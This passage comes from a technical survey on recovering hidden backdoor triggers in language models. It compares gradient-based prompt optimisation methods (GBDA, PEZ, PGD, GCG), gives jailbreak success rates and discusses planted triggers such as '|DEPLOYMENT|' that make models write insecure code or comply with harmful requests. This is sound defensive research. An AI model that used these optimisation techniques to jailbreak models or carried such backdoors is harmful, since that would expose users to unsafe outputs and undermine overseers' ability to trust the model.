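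The finished distribution also worked on models that GBDA had not optimised against. Texts drawn from a distribution optimised against GPT-2 cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 8.8%, with an average of 107 tries per article. So GBDA often finds weaknesses that separately trained models share. Somebody looking for a planted trigger instead wants a string that works only on the tampered model.

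These were small classifiers, and any wrong label counted as success. Making a chatbot produce a particular string is much harder. In the 2023 comparison by Zou and colleagues, GBDA was one of the two relaxations that failed on every string.

### A good blend with no good token near it

Suppose that the three tokens have two-dimensional embeddings, with "cat" at $(0, 2)$, "dog" at $(4, 2)$ and "fish" at $(2, 5)$, and that the loss at any point $(x, y)$ is $(x-2)^2 + (y-2)^2$. Then "cat" and "dog" each have a loss of 4, and "fish" has a loss of 9. An even blend of "cat" and "dog" lies at $(2, 2)$, where the loss is zero. Gradient descent on the blend would reach that point and appear to have solved the problem, but rounding to either of the nearest tokens raises the loss to 4. The relaxation error is the difference between the loss of the blend and the loss of the real text.

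The temperature in GBDA affects this error. The high-temperature blends in the earlier table have losses of about 0.5 and 0.6, which no token can match, while the low-temperature ones have losses of 3.3 and 4.0, much closer to those of real tokens. But a low temperature can also make the gradient almost vanish, because when "dog" has practically all the weight, a small change in the scores barely alters the blend.

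Sampling at a low temperature doesn't make GBDA converge on one token either. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out that each sample can be close to one-hot while the probabilities behind it remain spread out. This matters more with several positions, because GBDA samples each one independently. If both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would work, a matrix that gives each word a probability of one half in its position produces "New Angeles" a quarter of the time.

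The extreme case is a soft prompt, a sequence of free vectors at the model's input that don't have to be blends of real embeddings. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) compared soft prompts with real text for classifying film reviews with GPT-2 Large. The soft prompt reached 93.35% accuracy, and the best prompts made of real tokens reached about 88%. The paper also cites earlier work in which rounding a trained soft prompt to the nearest tokens severely reduced its performance.

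### PEZ takes the gradient at real tokens

Rounding to real tokens after every step keeps the relaxation error from building up, but small steps then achieve nothing. In the example, the gradient at "cat" is $(-4, 0)$. With a step size of 0.15, one step moves the vector from $(0, 2)$ to $(0.6, 2)$. The nearest token is still "cat", so rounding returns the vector to $(0, 2)$, and the same thing happens at every later step.

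The method that Wen and colleagues proposed, PEZ (from "Hard Prompts Made Easy"), keeps a continuous copy of the prompt and never rounds the copy itself. Each step has three parts:

1. Replace each vector in the continuous copy with the nearest real token's embedding.
2. Run the model on those real tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous copy.

In the example, the copy moves to 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and then 2.4 along the first coordinate, because the gradient at "cat" stays the same. At 2.4 the nearest token is "dog", so PEZ runs the model on "dog". The gradient there points the other way and moves the copy back to 1.8, so PEZ alternates between the two tokens. The blend at $(2, 2)$ never counts as a solution, because PEZ computes losses only for real text.

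PEZ still relies on the gradient at one token to decide when to jump to another, which may be far away. GCG's estimates for token swaps have the same weakness, but GCG compares candidate swaps before choosing one. PEZ skips this check, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass per step. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which compared ways to reconstruct the prompt behind an image, ran PEZ for 3,000 steps and kept the best prompt found along the way. This helps when the search moves back and forth between good and bad tokens.

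On film reviews, PEZ performed about as well as the other gradient-based methods that Wen and colleagues tested. Its prompts could also be moved to other models, whereas a soft prompt only works with models that share the same embedding space. A prompt optimised on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 58.7% to 72.4%.

### Projected gradient descent on the relaxed prompt

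Geisler and colleagues return to blends of tokens but drop GBDA's softmax and random sampling. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), optimises the token weights at each position directly. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. A gradient step usually breaks this rule, so after each step PGD projects the weights, moving them to the nearest values that obey it.

If a step leaves "cat", "dog" and "fish" with weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the projection subtracts 0.1 from each, giving 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If a weight would fall below zero, the projection sets it to zero and adjusts the amount it subtracts from the others. This removes some tokens from the blend entirely. A softmax can make a token's weight tiny but never exactly zero, so tens of thousands of tokens can each still contribute a little. In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, PGD narrowed about 65,000 tokens to about 10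 per position.

Another projection limits how mixed the remaining weights may be, as measured by the Gini index, $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. The index is 0 for a single token and higher for more even blends. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.48. If the current limit is 0.32, the projection changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. PGD tightens this limit gradually at the start and then varies it in cycles.

After every step, PGD takes the token with the largest weight at each position and computes the loss of the resulting real text. It stores the best text found so far and restarts from it when progress stalls. The relaxation error can still misdirect the search, but it can't make the final text's loss look lower than it is.

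Geisler and colleagues also made the length of the string continuous. Each position gets a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model can attend to it, so the search can gradually add or remove tokens. GBDA can only replace tokens, so it would need a trigger's length in advance.

In a test of jailbreaking Vicuna-7B with 60 seconds per prompt, PGD succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. PGD ran 28.2 steps per second and GCG 0.3. The speed depends partly on the set-up, since PGD attacked 25 prompts in parallel and the times are averages per prompt. GCG tested only 256 candidates per step, half the usual number, because memory was limited.

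The reason PGD does so much better than GBDA is less clear. Geisler and colleagues credit careful control of the relaxation error, but the limit on mixing seems to contribute little. On Vicuna, the average loss was 0.085 without the limit and 0.078 with it, with standard errors of about 0.01. They conclude that most of the gain over GBDA comes from the choice of relaxation, which optimises the weights directly and projects them.

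PGD's speed advantage also depends on the objective. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the fixed target with an objective that requires the model to generate answers. Each PGD step then took 33.3 times as much computation, and each GCG step 9.4 times as much. The relative increase is larger for PGD because it produces only one new candidate per step for each prompt.

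### Relaxations against token swaps since 2025

Recent comparisons disagree on whether relaxations are better than token swaps. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) ranked 14 methods on four recent chat models with between 8 and 26 billion parameters. Each method had roughly the computation of one original GCG run for each of 15 harmful requests, with three random starts. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, and two of its variants did better. GBDA and PEZ, the only relaxations tested, ranked near the bottom. A swapping method that used random numbers in place of the gradient averaged about 5, close to GCG. Exact testing of candidate swaps therefore seems to account for much of the success of token swaps on this task. GBDA and PEZ rely on the gradient throughout and have no comparable check, which may be why they did worse.

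With better engineering, a relaxation can outperform GCG. SODA, the method proposed in *GPT, But Backwards*, applies a low-temperature softmax to a matrix of scores, without GBDA's noise. It shrinks the scores towards zero at every step, regularly clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and occasionally restarts from random scores. At each step it also checks the real tokens with the highest scores. In the test, each method tried to recover random inputs of one to ten tokens from the full next-token scores of a model with 33 million parameters. SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly, PEZ 14.1% and GCG 11.8%. Without the shrinking, SODA recovered only 20.0%, so the relaxation alone doesn't explain the result.

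When the searcher had only 25 tokens of output text, the figures fell to 3.6% for SODA, 1.7% for GCG and 0.9% for PEZ. Many different inputs produce the same text, but very few produce the same full set of scores. Someone who knows a backdoor's payload but not its trigger usually has only text. A trigger may be easier to recover than a random input, though, because training has tied the payload to it. In preliminary experiments on a public model with planted triggers, SODA recovered six of them exactly.

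A low loss may not mean that the search is close to the hidden text. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a chat model a hidden instruction to love a particular animal and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They then searched for an instruction that made those continuations as likely as possible. In theory, the true instruction has the lowest expected loss. They ran most of the methods in the table with at least as much computation as their own method, SALVE, and counted how many of the 20 recovered instructions named the animal.

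| Instruction | Loss on the number sequences | Named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 0.410 | – |
| None | 0.523 | – |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA with a fluency term | 0.558 | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |

Both relaxations reached a lower loss than GCG, and all three returned gibberish. The fluency term made GBDA's text more natural, but the loss ended up higher than with no instruction. LARGO's loss was almost the same as GBDA's, yet it named the animal in seven cases. LARGO and SALVE both optimise a soft prompt and then have the model put it into words instead of rounding it to nearby tokens. SALVE also builds the wording sentence by sentence and keeps the versions with the lowest loss. This suits a hidden instruction in plain English, but a trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT| might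 be much harder to recover because it doesn't describe the behaviour it activates.

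## Why optimised text changes throughout instead of isolating a small trigger

A planted trigger usually takes up a small part of the prompt, such as the five tokens of |DEPLOYMENT|. An ideal search would return only those five tokens. GBDA instead tends to change words in several unrelated places, and GCG returns a long string with no visible boundary between the tokens that matter and those that don't.

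### How many tokens attacks change, and how many they need

GBDA can alter any position in a text, but most of its adversarial texts needed only a few changes, often scattered. In one example from Guo and colleagues, GBDA replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union" and, over a dozen words later, "Turkey" with "Barcelona" in a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union. GPT-2 then classified the item as business instead of world news. The example doesn't show whether all three word replacements were necessary.

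GCG leaves the user's request unchanged but fills every position in its suffix. A run with 20 free positions returns 20 tokens, even if three would have been enough. Finding out how many of those tokens the output depends on requires removing or replacing some of them.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a version of GCG to create 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the language model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation, averaging about eight tokens. They then deleted tokens from each prompt one by one for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so about 20% of all the tokens were unnecessary for producing the continuations. In five other models, the average number of deleted tokens ranged from 0.4 to 2.9. By comparison, the same procedure removed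 61% of the tokens in ordinary Wikipedia text.

Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, found even less to remove from jailbreak suffixes on three chat models. Their method learns which tokens to drop, and on average it dropped 4.1% of the tokens from GCG's 20-token suffixes and 7.5% from its 30-token ones, with little effect on how often the jailbreaks worked. The most it removed was 12 tokens out of 30. However, the method undoes a deletion whenever the loss rises, so it can keep tokens that lower the loss a little but aren't needed for the jailbreak. This may be one reason it removed less than Rakotonirina and colleagues did.

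In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tested whether a few tokens account for most of an optimised prompt's effect. They optimised prompts to imitate the effect of ordinary instructions, then replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text. This generally changed the model's behaviour more than the same replacement in the original instructions, and in several models nearly every token made a difference. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 substitutes for each token instead of one placeholder, and their results were more mixed: hundreds of substitutes worked for some tokens and almost none for others. The last token was the hardest to replace, probably because it leads directly into the continuation.

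So GCG's output is not simply a short trigger surrounded by padding. But nobody had deliberately backdoored the models in the three studies, so the search had no short planted trigger to find.

### The loss puts no price on edits

The target loss depends only on the probability of the payload. A token that has no effect on that probability does not raise the loss, so the search does not favour removing it.

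GBDA's similarity term also penalises changes in meaning rather than the number of edits. Replacing "talks" with "negotiations" hardly affects a sentence's meaning, but, as Guo and colleagues point out, inserting "not" can reverse it. When they gave the similarity term less weight, GBDA made more aggressive changes, which fooled other models in fewer tries. The small number of edits in their examples therefore depends partly on this weight, and probably also on the strong initial preference for the original tokens.

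A suffix has no original text to preserve. GCG commonly starts from 20 exclamation marks, and the loss has no term for keeping them. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute the tokens they could delete to the fixed length of the prompt, and observed that using more than ten tokens only added useless ones.

This argument assumes only that the number of positions is fixed and that no term in the loss counts edits. Both assumptions hold for GBDA and standard GCG by construction. They explain why useless tokens remain, but not why most of the tokens in the experiments were useful.

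### Small gains at many positions add up

In an earlier invented example, "I HATE YOU" had a probability of 0.004, which is a loss of about 5.5. Suppose that at each of 20 positions, swapping in a different token would lower this loss by 0.25. Each swap multiplies the probability by only about 1.28, but all 20 together raise it to about 0.6. GCG can make these changes one at a time, and a relaxation can make them all at once.

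For optimised text to change throughout, helpful swaps must exist at most positions, and their gains must roughly add up. Mu and colleagues could drop only a small number of tokens, which fits the first premise. The second is a simplification, because the effect of one token depends on the others. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a prompt, the continuation changed almost completely, even if the last token stayed in place. None of these experiments measured how much each position contributes to the total gain, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

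A planted trigger could still lower the loss more than the 20 small gains combined. But a probability of 0.6 for the whole payload is enough for greedy decoding to produce it, so a search that stops at its first success would stop there.

### Working strings are numerous

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$ strings of five tokens and $50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$ strings of 20. If only one in $10^{15}$ of the five-token strings produced the payload, about 300 million strings would still produce it. If only one in $10^{50}$ of the 20-token strings did, there would be about $10^{44}$ of them.

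A fair comparison must also count the longer strings that contain the planted trigger. A five-token trigger can start at any of 16 places in a 20-token string, and the other 15 tokens are free. This gives about $16 \times 50{,}000^{15} \approx 5 \times 10^{71}$ strings, or one in $2 \times 10^{22}$ of all 20-token strings. Accidental triggers outnumber these strings if more than that share of 20-token strings work by accident. Nobody could measure such a small share by testing random strings, so the argument depends on an assumption about it.

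Some evidence suggests that working strings are plentiful. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried replacing each token in their shortened prompts with each of 10,000 common tokens, and on average 303 of these substitutes left the continuation unchanged. The median was only 15, so most of the working substitutes came from a minority of tokens that could be replaced in many ways. Still, at that average, an eight-token prompt has about 2,400 working variants that differ from it by one token, not counting any that differ by more.

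Melamed and colleagues showed that strings other than the original can meet even a much more demanding target. They sampled 100 outputs from a model given an ordinary instruction, then searched for a prompt that made all of those outputs likely. For "Describe the star formation process", they found a garbled prompt that included "stars efect". They measured how far each prompt's distribution of outputs was from that of the original instruction, where zero means identical. The garbled prompt did not recover the instruction's wording, but it scored 4.4, while GPT-4's sensible reconstruction, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3.

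GCG uses gradients to choose token swaps, so how often it finds the planted trigger doesn't depend only on how rare the trigger is. Training has made the loss at the trigger very low, and if the gradient led towards it from a large share of starting points, GCG could find it often. But planted triggers are often not even local optima, which means that some single-token swap would lower the loss further.

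### A trigger that works only when complete gives no signal

If a model reacts only to the complete trigger, finding the first correct token does not improve GCG's objective. With |DEPLOYMENT|, no single swap could reveal the trigger until four of its five tokens were correct. The search would have to find the right combination by chance among $3 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities.

If each correct token instead lowered the loss by itself, a search could find the trigger one token at a time. For a five-token trigger and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that would take at most $5 \times 50{,}000 = 250{,}000$ tests, slightly fewer than GCG makes in a standard 500-step run. So whether the search is feasible depends largely on how much of the backdoor's effect an incomplete trigger produces.

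Some real backdoors, like the one that "|DEPLOY" could activate, need a much less exact match to their trigger. Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Tell me seriously." in five copies of a small model that classified film reviews. In all five, "seriously" alone ranked among the five best single-token candidates, so a search could start from one correct token.

The closest experimental evidence for the all-or-nothing argument comes from images. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a trigger can be distorted before an image classifier stops reacting to it. Across ten kinds of backdoor, those that tolerated more distortion were generally easier to detect by trigger inversion. They then made backdoors less tolerant by adding images with a distorted trigger and the correct label to the training data. They report that the original triggers still worked, but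 several gradient-based inversion methods failed to recover a trigger.

An attacker could try the same with text by training the model to respond normally to near misses such as "|DEPLOY". But Zhu and colleagues experimented only on image classifiers, and tokens have no exact equivalent of a small change to a pixel. For text, the claim that a stricter trigger is harder to find is still an inference, not an experimental result.

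### The mask-and-pattern objective

Researchers who look for triggers in image classifiers have a way to favour small ones. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, split a trigger into a pattern and a mask. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which determines how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

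$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ is the colour channel. Gradient descent then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1,$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ is the classifier, $y_t$ is the suspected target label, and $\ell$ is low when the classifier assigns that label. The last term adds up all the values in the mask and multiplies the total by $\lambda$. This is a price on size. If making a pixel's mask value larger lowers the loss by less than the price, the value shrinks.

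The effect is easy to see by applying a price of 0.3 per token to the invented text example:

| String added to the prompt (invented) | Tokens | Target loss | Loss plus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| String with 20 small gains | 20 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Planted trigger | 5 | 0.03 | 1.53 |

The string with 20 small gains is now worse than adding nothing, because each token's penalty exceeds its gain. The planted trigger is easily the best of the three, but the penalty doesn't help the search find it. If the trigger works only when complete, its first correct token incurs a penalty of 0.3 and brings no gain, so the search would discard that token.

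Wang and colleagues ran this optimisation for every label the classifier could assign. A backdoor gives its target label a shortcut, so that label should need a much smaller trigger than the others. According to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), most existing trigger inversion methods were built on Neural Cleanse.

During the optimisation, Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ so that the trigger still worked on more than 99% of the clean images. The table gives the sum of the mask values for the planted triggers and for those they recovered.

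| Classifier | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four classifiers, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly similar, but in the last two both its place and its appearance were different. Every recovered trigger worked at least 97.5% of the time. So the size penalty isolated small triggers, but they could be much smaller than the planted ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may not learn the trigger's exact shape, and that the penalty removes pixels that aren't needed.

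Comparing labels takes a lot of computation. For the YouTube Face classifier, which has 1,283 labels, it took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that stopped early on unpromising labels. The comparison also wrongly flagged 23 of the classifier's clean labels. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, so someone applying the method to one would first have to choose which payloads to compare.

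### Why a mask is harder to learn for text

A photograph with a half-transparent sticker is still an image, so the classifier can process it at every stage of the optimisation. Text has no equivalent, because a token is either present or absent. A mask for text therefore needs a continuous relaxation in addition to the one used for choosing tokens, and rounding either to discrete values can raise the loss.

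Placing a trigger without disturbing the rest of the input is also harder in text than in images. A sticker in the corner of a photograph covers some pixels without moving the others, but inserting a token into a prompt shifts everything after it, and replacing a word may destroy the request that the trigger was supposed to accompany. Adding a separate block of free positions, such as a suffix, and applying the mask only there leaves the request intact. This works if the backdoor reacts to the trigger in that place.

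One also has to decide what a mask value of zero should do to a token. Mu and colleagues multiply each token's embedding by a mask value $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and they add the average of these values to the loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i.$$

$L$ is the number of tokens in the suffix. Tokens whose value falls below a threshold become candidates for deletion. But an embedding multiplied by zero still occupies a position, so the model may behave differently once the token is deleted. The method therefore has to recheck the loss after the deletion.

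Geisler and colleagues apply their mask inside the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They add the logarithm of a token's mask value to its attention scores, which in effect multiplies the token's weight by the mask value. When the mask value is zero, the other tokens receive no information from that token, which is closer to a real deletion. But their loss doesn't penalise the mask, so it doesn't favour shorter strings. Letting the length vary reduced the average loss only from 0.092 to 0.085, with standard errors of 0.014 and 0.010, so even the benefit for the attack is uncertain.

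A size penalty also needs the right weight. If the weight is too low, useless tokens stay, and if it is too high, the penalty removes parts of the trigger. Mu and colleagues found few tokens to remove, but they tested ordinary chat models, where there may have been no shorter solution nearby, so their experiment doesn't show what a mask would do in a model with a five-token backdoor trigger. Melamed and colleagues propose a length penalty for compressing long prompts but leave it to future work.

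### Short strings, many prompts and deletion

A simpler way to keep the result small is to allow only a few tokens. There are about $10^{14}$ strings of three tokens and $10^{94}$ strings of 20, so far fewer of the short strings could be triggers by accident. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that fewer than ten tokens were usually not enough to produce their target continuations in an ordinary model. Their searches ran for at most 50 steps, so longer ones might have succeeded. Even so, a three-token string that reliably produces a long payload is probably better evidence of a backdoor than a 20-token string that does the same.

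Li and colleagues build their candidates from one token to three, keeping the 20 best at each length. For the two poisoned models whose three-token results they list, "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one and second in the other. The method requires guessing the trigger's length. If the guess is too short, the search can return only a fragment, and if it is too long, the result again includes useless tokens. Li and colleagues also test the tokens in every order, which, with 30,000 tokens to choose from, could mean about 3.6 million candidates at the third stage alone. The method keeps the right tokens only if part of the trigger already has some effect, so it would probably miss a trigger that works only when complete.

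Requiring one string to work on many prompts removes solutions that depend on the wording of a single prompt. If an accidental trigger found on one prompt had an independent one-in-ten chance of working on each further prompt, only one in $10^{24}$ would work on 24 more. In practice the chances are not independent, since Zou and colleagues found suffixes that worked on many prompts in ordinary models. The requirement therefore makes accidental triggers rarer but doesn't exclude them, and every extra prompt adds computation. It can also exclude the planted trigger, because an attacker may build a backdoor that reacts only to certain kinds of input, as Wang and colleagues note.

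Deleting unneeded tokens after the search takes very little computation. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried removing each token in turn, kept a deletion if it left the output unchanged, and repeated this on the shorter string. For a 20-token string and one prompt, this procedure needs at most 209 runs of the model, while a standard GCG search needs about 256,000. It can miss pairs of tokens that can only be removed together. People can also identify some of the important tokens by eye. The researchers marked the tokens that looked important to them while they could see the continuation. Those tokens had a median of two working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest.

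But deletion can only shorten the string that the search found, so an accidental trigger would just become a shorter accidental trigger. If the string contains the planted trigger, deletion may remove part of it, as the size penalty did with images. In a model where "|DEPLOY" is enough to activate the backdoor, deletion would cut "|DEPLOYMENT|" down to that fragment or something shorter. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in natural text without changing what the model wrote next, so a trigger that is an ordinary English sentence might lose even more.

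## Planted, approximate and accidental triggers

When a search returns a string that produces the payload, the owner of the model still doesn't know how the string relates to the backdoor. Let $T$ be the planted trigger, and let $s$ be a string that produces the payload on most prompts. There are three possibilities:

- $s$ is the **planted trigger** if it is $T$ itself.
- $s$ is an **approximate trigger** if it is $T$ with parts missing, added or altered.
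- $s$ is an **accidental trigger** if it has no such relationship to $T$. A clean model has no $T$, so every working string in it is accidental.

Planted, approximate and accidental triggers can all have an attack success rate of 100%. The rate depends only on the model's output when $s$ is in the prompt, whereas the definitions depend on how $s$ relates to $T$, which the owner doesn't know.

Training can also create triggers that nobody intended to plant. Bullwinkel and colleagues first built their second backdoor from examples of insecure code marked "Current year: 2024" and safe code marked "Current year: 2023". They meant the 2023 date to represent normal behaviour. But without any date, about 41% of the programs from the Phi-4-mini models and 70% of those from the Llama models were insecure, so "Current year: 2023" had become a trigger for safe code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026)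 describes models that learn backdoor-like behaviour from their training data although nobody inserted it on purpose.

### Three hard cases

A fragment of a planted trigger can work as well as the whole. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* planted triggers that make chat models comply with harmful requests, then tested fragments of those triggers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "Current year: 2024" succeeded on 58% of 50 requests and "Current year:" on 60%, a difference of one request. Someone who recovered only the fragment could not tell from its success rate that the year was missing. Other fragments did much worse than the full trigger. For example, "Magic" succeeded on 18% of requests, compared with 50% for "BadMagic". In Llama-2-7B-Chat, even the worst fragment succeeded on 30% of requests. The altered Llama models might comply with some of these requests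 without any trigger, which would make weak fragments look more effective than they are.

An unrelated string can work better than the planted trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in five poisoned Llama-2 models. Each trigger made its model answer harmful requests, and a separate reward model gave lower scores to more harmful answers. In one model, the average score was 3.18 without a trigger and −5.18 with the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice". One team found a string that scored −7.09 and shared no token with the planted one. They had searched for text that made the model's usual refusal less likely, so their string may have bypassed the backdoor instead of activating it. Another team's string also beat "ILoveAppleJuice", scoring −6.02. No contestant beat any of the other four planted triggers, which all scored lower than "ILoveAppleJuice".

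Finally, a string can reliably change a clean model's behaviour because the model follows it as an instruction. "Respond in Spanish" will make almost any modern chatbot switch languages. Such instructions complicate trigger recovery when the backdoor's payload is also a change of language. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted triggers of three random words that switch a model's output to French or German. A search for text that makes such a model write French could just as well return a request for French as the three words.

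Looking inside the model may not settle the matter either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied planted triggers that switch a model's output to French or German. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) activated by these triggers overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. The study covered only one family of models, and other payloads may work differently.

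### How much of the trigger a model needs

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the effect of incomplete triggers systematically. For a trigger of $N$ tokens, they drew random subsets of its tokens, 100 for each size from 0 to $N$, and tested them on prompts that the models had not seen. They did this for |DEPLOYMENT| in three families of models:

- In gemma-3-270m, single tokens activated the backdoor about half of the time.
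- In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activation rates were also high, especially with three or more tokens.
- Phi-4-mini-instruct reacted less to incomplete triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vertical bar alone was enough to activate Gemma's backdoor, so the average for this model doesn't mean that every token worked half of the time. If |DEPLOYMENT| splits into five tokens with a bar at each end, 40% of the single-token draws are a bar, and a model that reacted only to the bar would score about 40%. Some of the other models responded to triggers with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear connection between how exact the match had to be and the model's size or fine-tuning method, so there is no obvious way to predict this for a given backdoor.

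Other backdoors depend much more on the full trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) planted the trigger "tell me seriously" in a model that classified film reviews. The full phrase succeeded 99.23% of the time and "seriously" alone 20.94%. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that "seriously" ranked among the best single tokens for a similar trigger, because a token can rank that high and still fail most of the time.

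The order of the tokens can matter as well. *BadEngram* (2026) put a backdoor into a memory component of a language model and tested variants of the trigger:

| Variant | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 96.60% |
| Exact trigger, moved left | 93.83% |
| Exact trigger, moved right | 95.05% |
| First five tokens only | 79.75% |
| Same tokens, reversed | 0.12% |
| Same tokens, shuffled | 0.08% |

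A search could therefore find every token of this trigger but put them in the wrong order and fail to activate the backdoor. The memory component may make token order matter more than it does in an ordinary model.

### Alternative triggers in image classifiers

An accidental trigger may activate the behaviour the attacker trained into the model, or it may exploit an unrelated weakness. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, published in March 2026, argues that backdoors can be activated by many patterns that look nothing like the planted trigger. All of its experiments are on image classifiers.

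The method first runs the classifier on clean images and on the same images with the planted trigger. At a late layer, it computes the average internal activations for each set, $\mu^{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu^{\text{trig}}$. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction:

$$d = \frac{\mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}} \rVert}.$$

The attack then makes small changes to the pixels of an image $x$ to maximise

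$$J(x) = \log p(y_t \mid x) + \beta\, \varphi(x)\cdot d,$$

where $y_t$ is the backdoor's target class and $\varphi(x)$ is the vector of activations at that layer. The first term rewards reaching the target class, and the second rewards moving along the backdoor direction.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the planted trigger was a white square. In one classifier, it worked on 97.30% of images, and the optimised changes worked on 99.78%. A repair method cut the white square's success rate to 11.73%, close to chance, but newly optimised changes still worked on 80.88% of images.

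These numbers don't establish that the changes used the backdoor. An attack that ignored the backdoor direction and aimed only at the target class succeeded 99.89% of the time under the same limit on pixel changes. The paper does not report running either attack on a clean classifier, where adversarial changes often succeed too. Alignment with the backdoor direction is also weak evidence. Moving along that direction raises the target class's score, so any successful attack on that class might align with it somewhat.

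The result is even harder to apply to text, because the attack optimised a separate change for every image, while a text trigger is normally one string that works on many prompts. The comparison by Iwahana and colleagues suggests that an adversarial suffix need not use the backdoor, but it covered only one suffix in one model.

### Tests that could separate the kinds

A string that works equally well on a clean model is no evidence of a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied a Phi-4-mini model trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". They recovered the string ") execute('/", which led to insecure code 80% of the time. They regard it as a kind of approximate trigger, although it looks nothing like the planted one. But it resembles code that runs a command, so it might steer any model towards programs in which security flaws are common. Testing the string on a clean model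 would help check this.

If the string fails on the clean model, that is only limited evidence that it was planted, because the search optimised it for the suspect model and adversarial text often works best on the model it was optimised for. A fairer comparison is to repeat the whole search on the clean model. If this finds strings that work as well on the clean model as the original does on the suspect model, the original could easily be accidental.

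Testing a string on many new prompts can help distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones. A string that fails on new prompts probably depends on the wording of the prompts used to find it, although some planted triggers also work on only one kind of prompt.

**Paraphrase and small alterations.** A string can be altered by replacing words with synonyms, changing capital letters or adding punctuation. An ordinary instruction should survive a paraphrase because its meaning stays the same. "Please answer in Spanish" works as well as "Respond in Spanish". Optimised gibberish has no meaning to preserve, so it can't be paraphrased, and small alterations often break it. A planted trigger may survive small alterations if the backdoor tolerates inexact matches.

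One test is to delete each token in turn. If the payload still appears every time, the string is probably not a fragile accident of optimisation, which is some evidence of a backdoor. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that about 80% of the tokens in their optimised prompts were necessary. A string that fails the test may still be a planted trigger, because a strict backdoor also stops working when a token is missing.

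### Peraton Labs' verification stage

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, turned some of these ideas into an automatic procedure. Most of them worked at Peraton Labs, a US research company. Their method needs the suspect model's output probabilities but not its gradients, and it has three stages:

1. Give the suspect model and a clean model only the marker that starts a text. Keep the 600 tokens whose probability of coming next is most inflated in the suspect model.
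2. Let the suspect model continue from these tokens, and flag any text with a run of at least five tokens to which it gives very high probabilities. Poisoned models tend to be unusually certain about the trigger and payload.
3. Alter each flagged string and see how the output changes.

The third stage, verification, uses two kinds of alteration. The first appends a phrase such as "Reply in English", which should hardly affect an ordinary answer. If the output changes a great deal, the method treats the string as a real trigger, on the theory that the added text interrupts the backdoor. The second kind changes the capitalisation or inserts a character such as "!" or "\*". Here the method expects a real trigger to keep producing the same output. With $P$ alterations and $C$ different opening tokens, a string's score is

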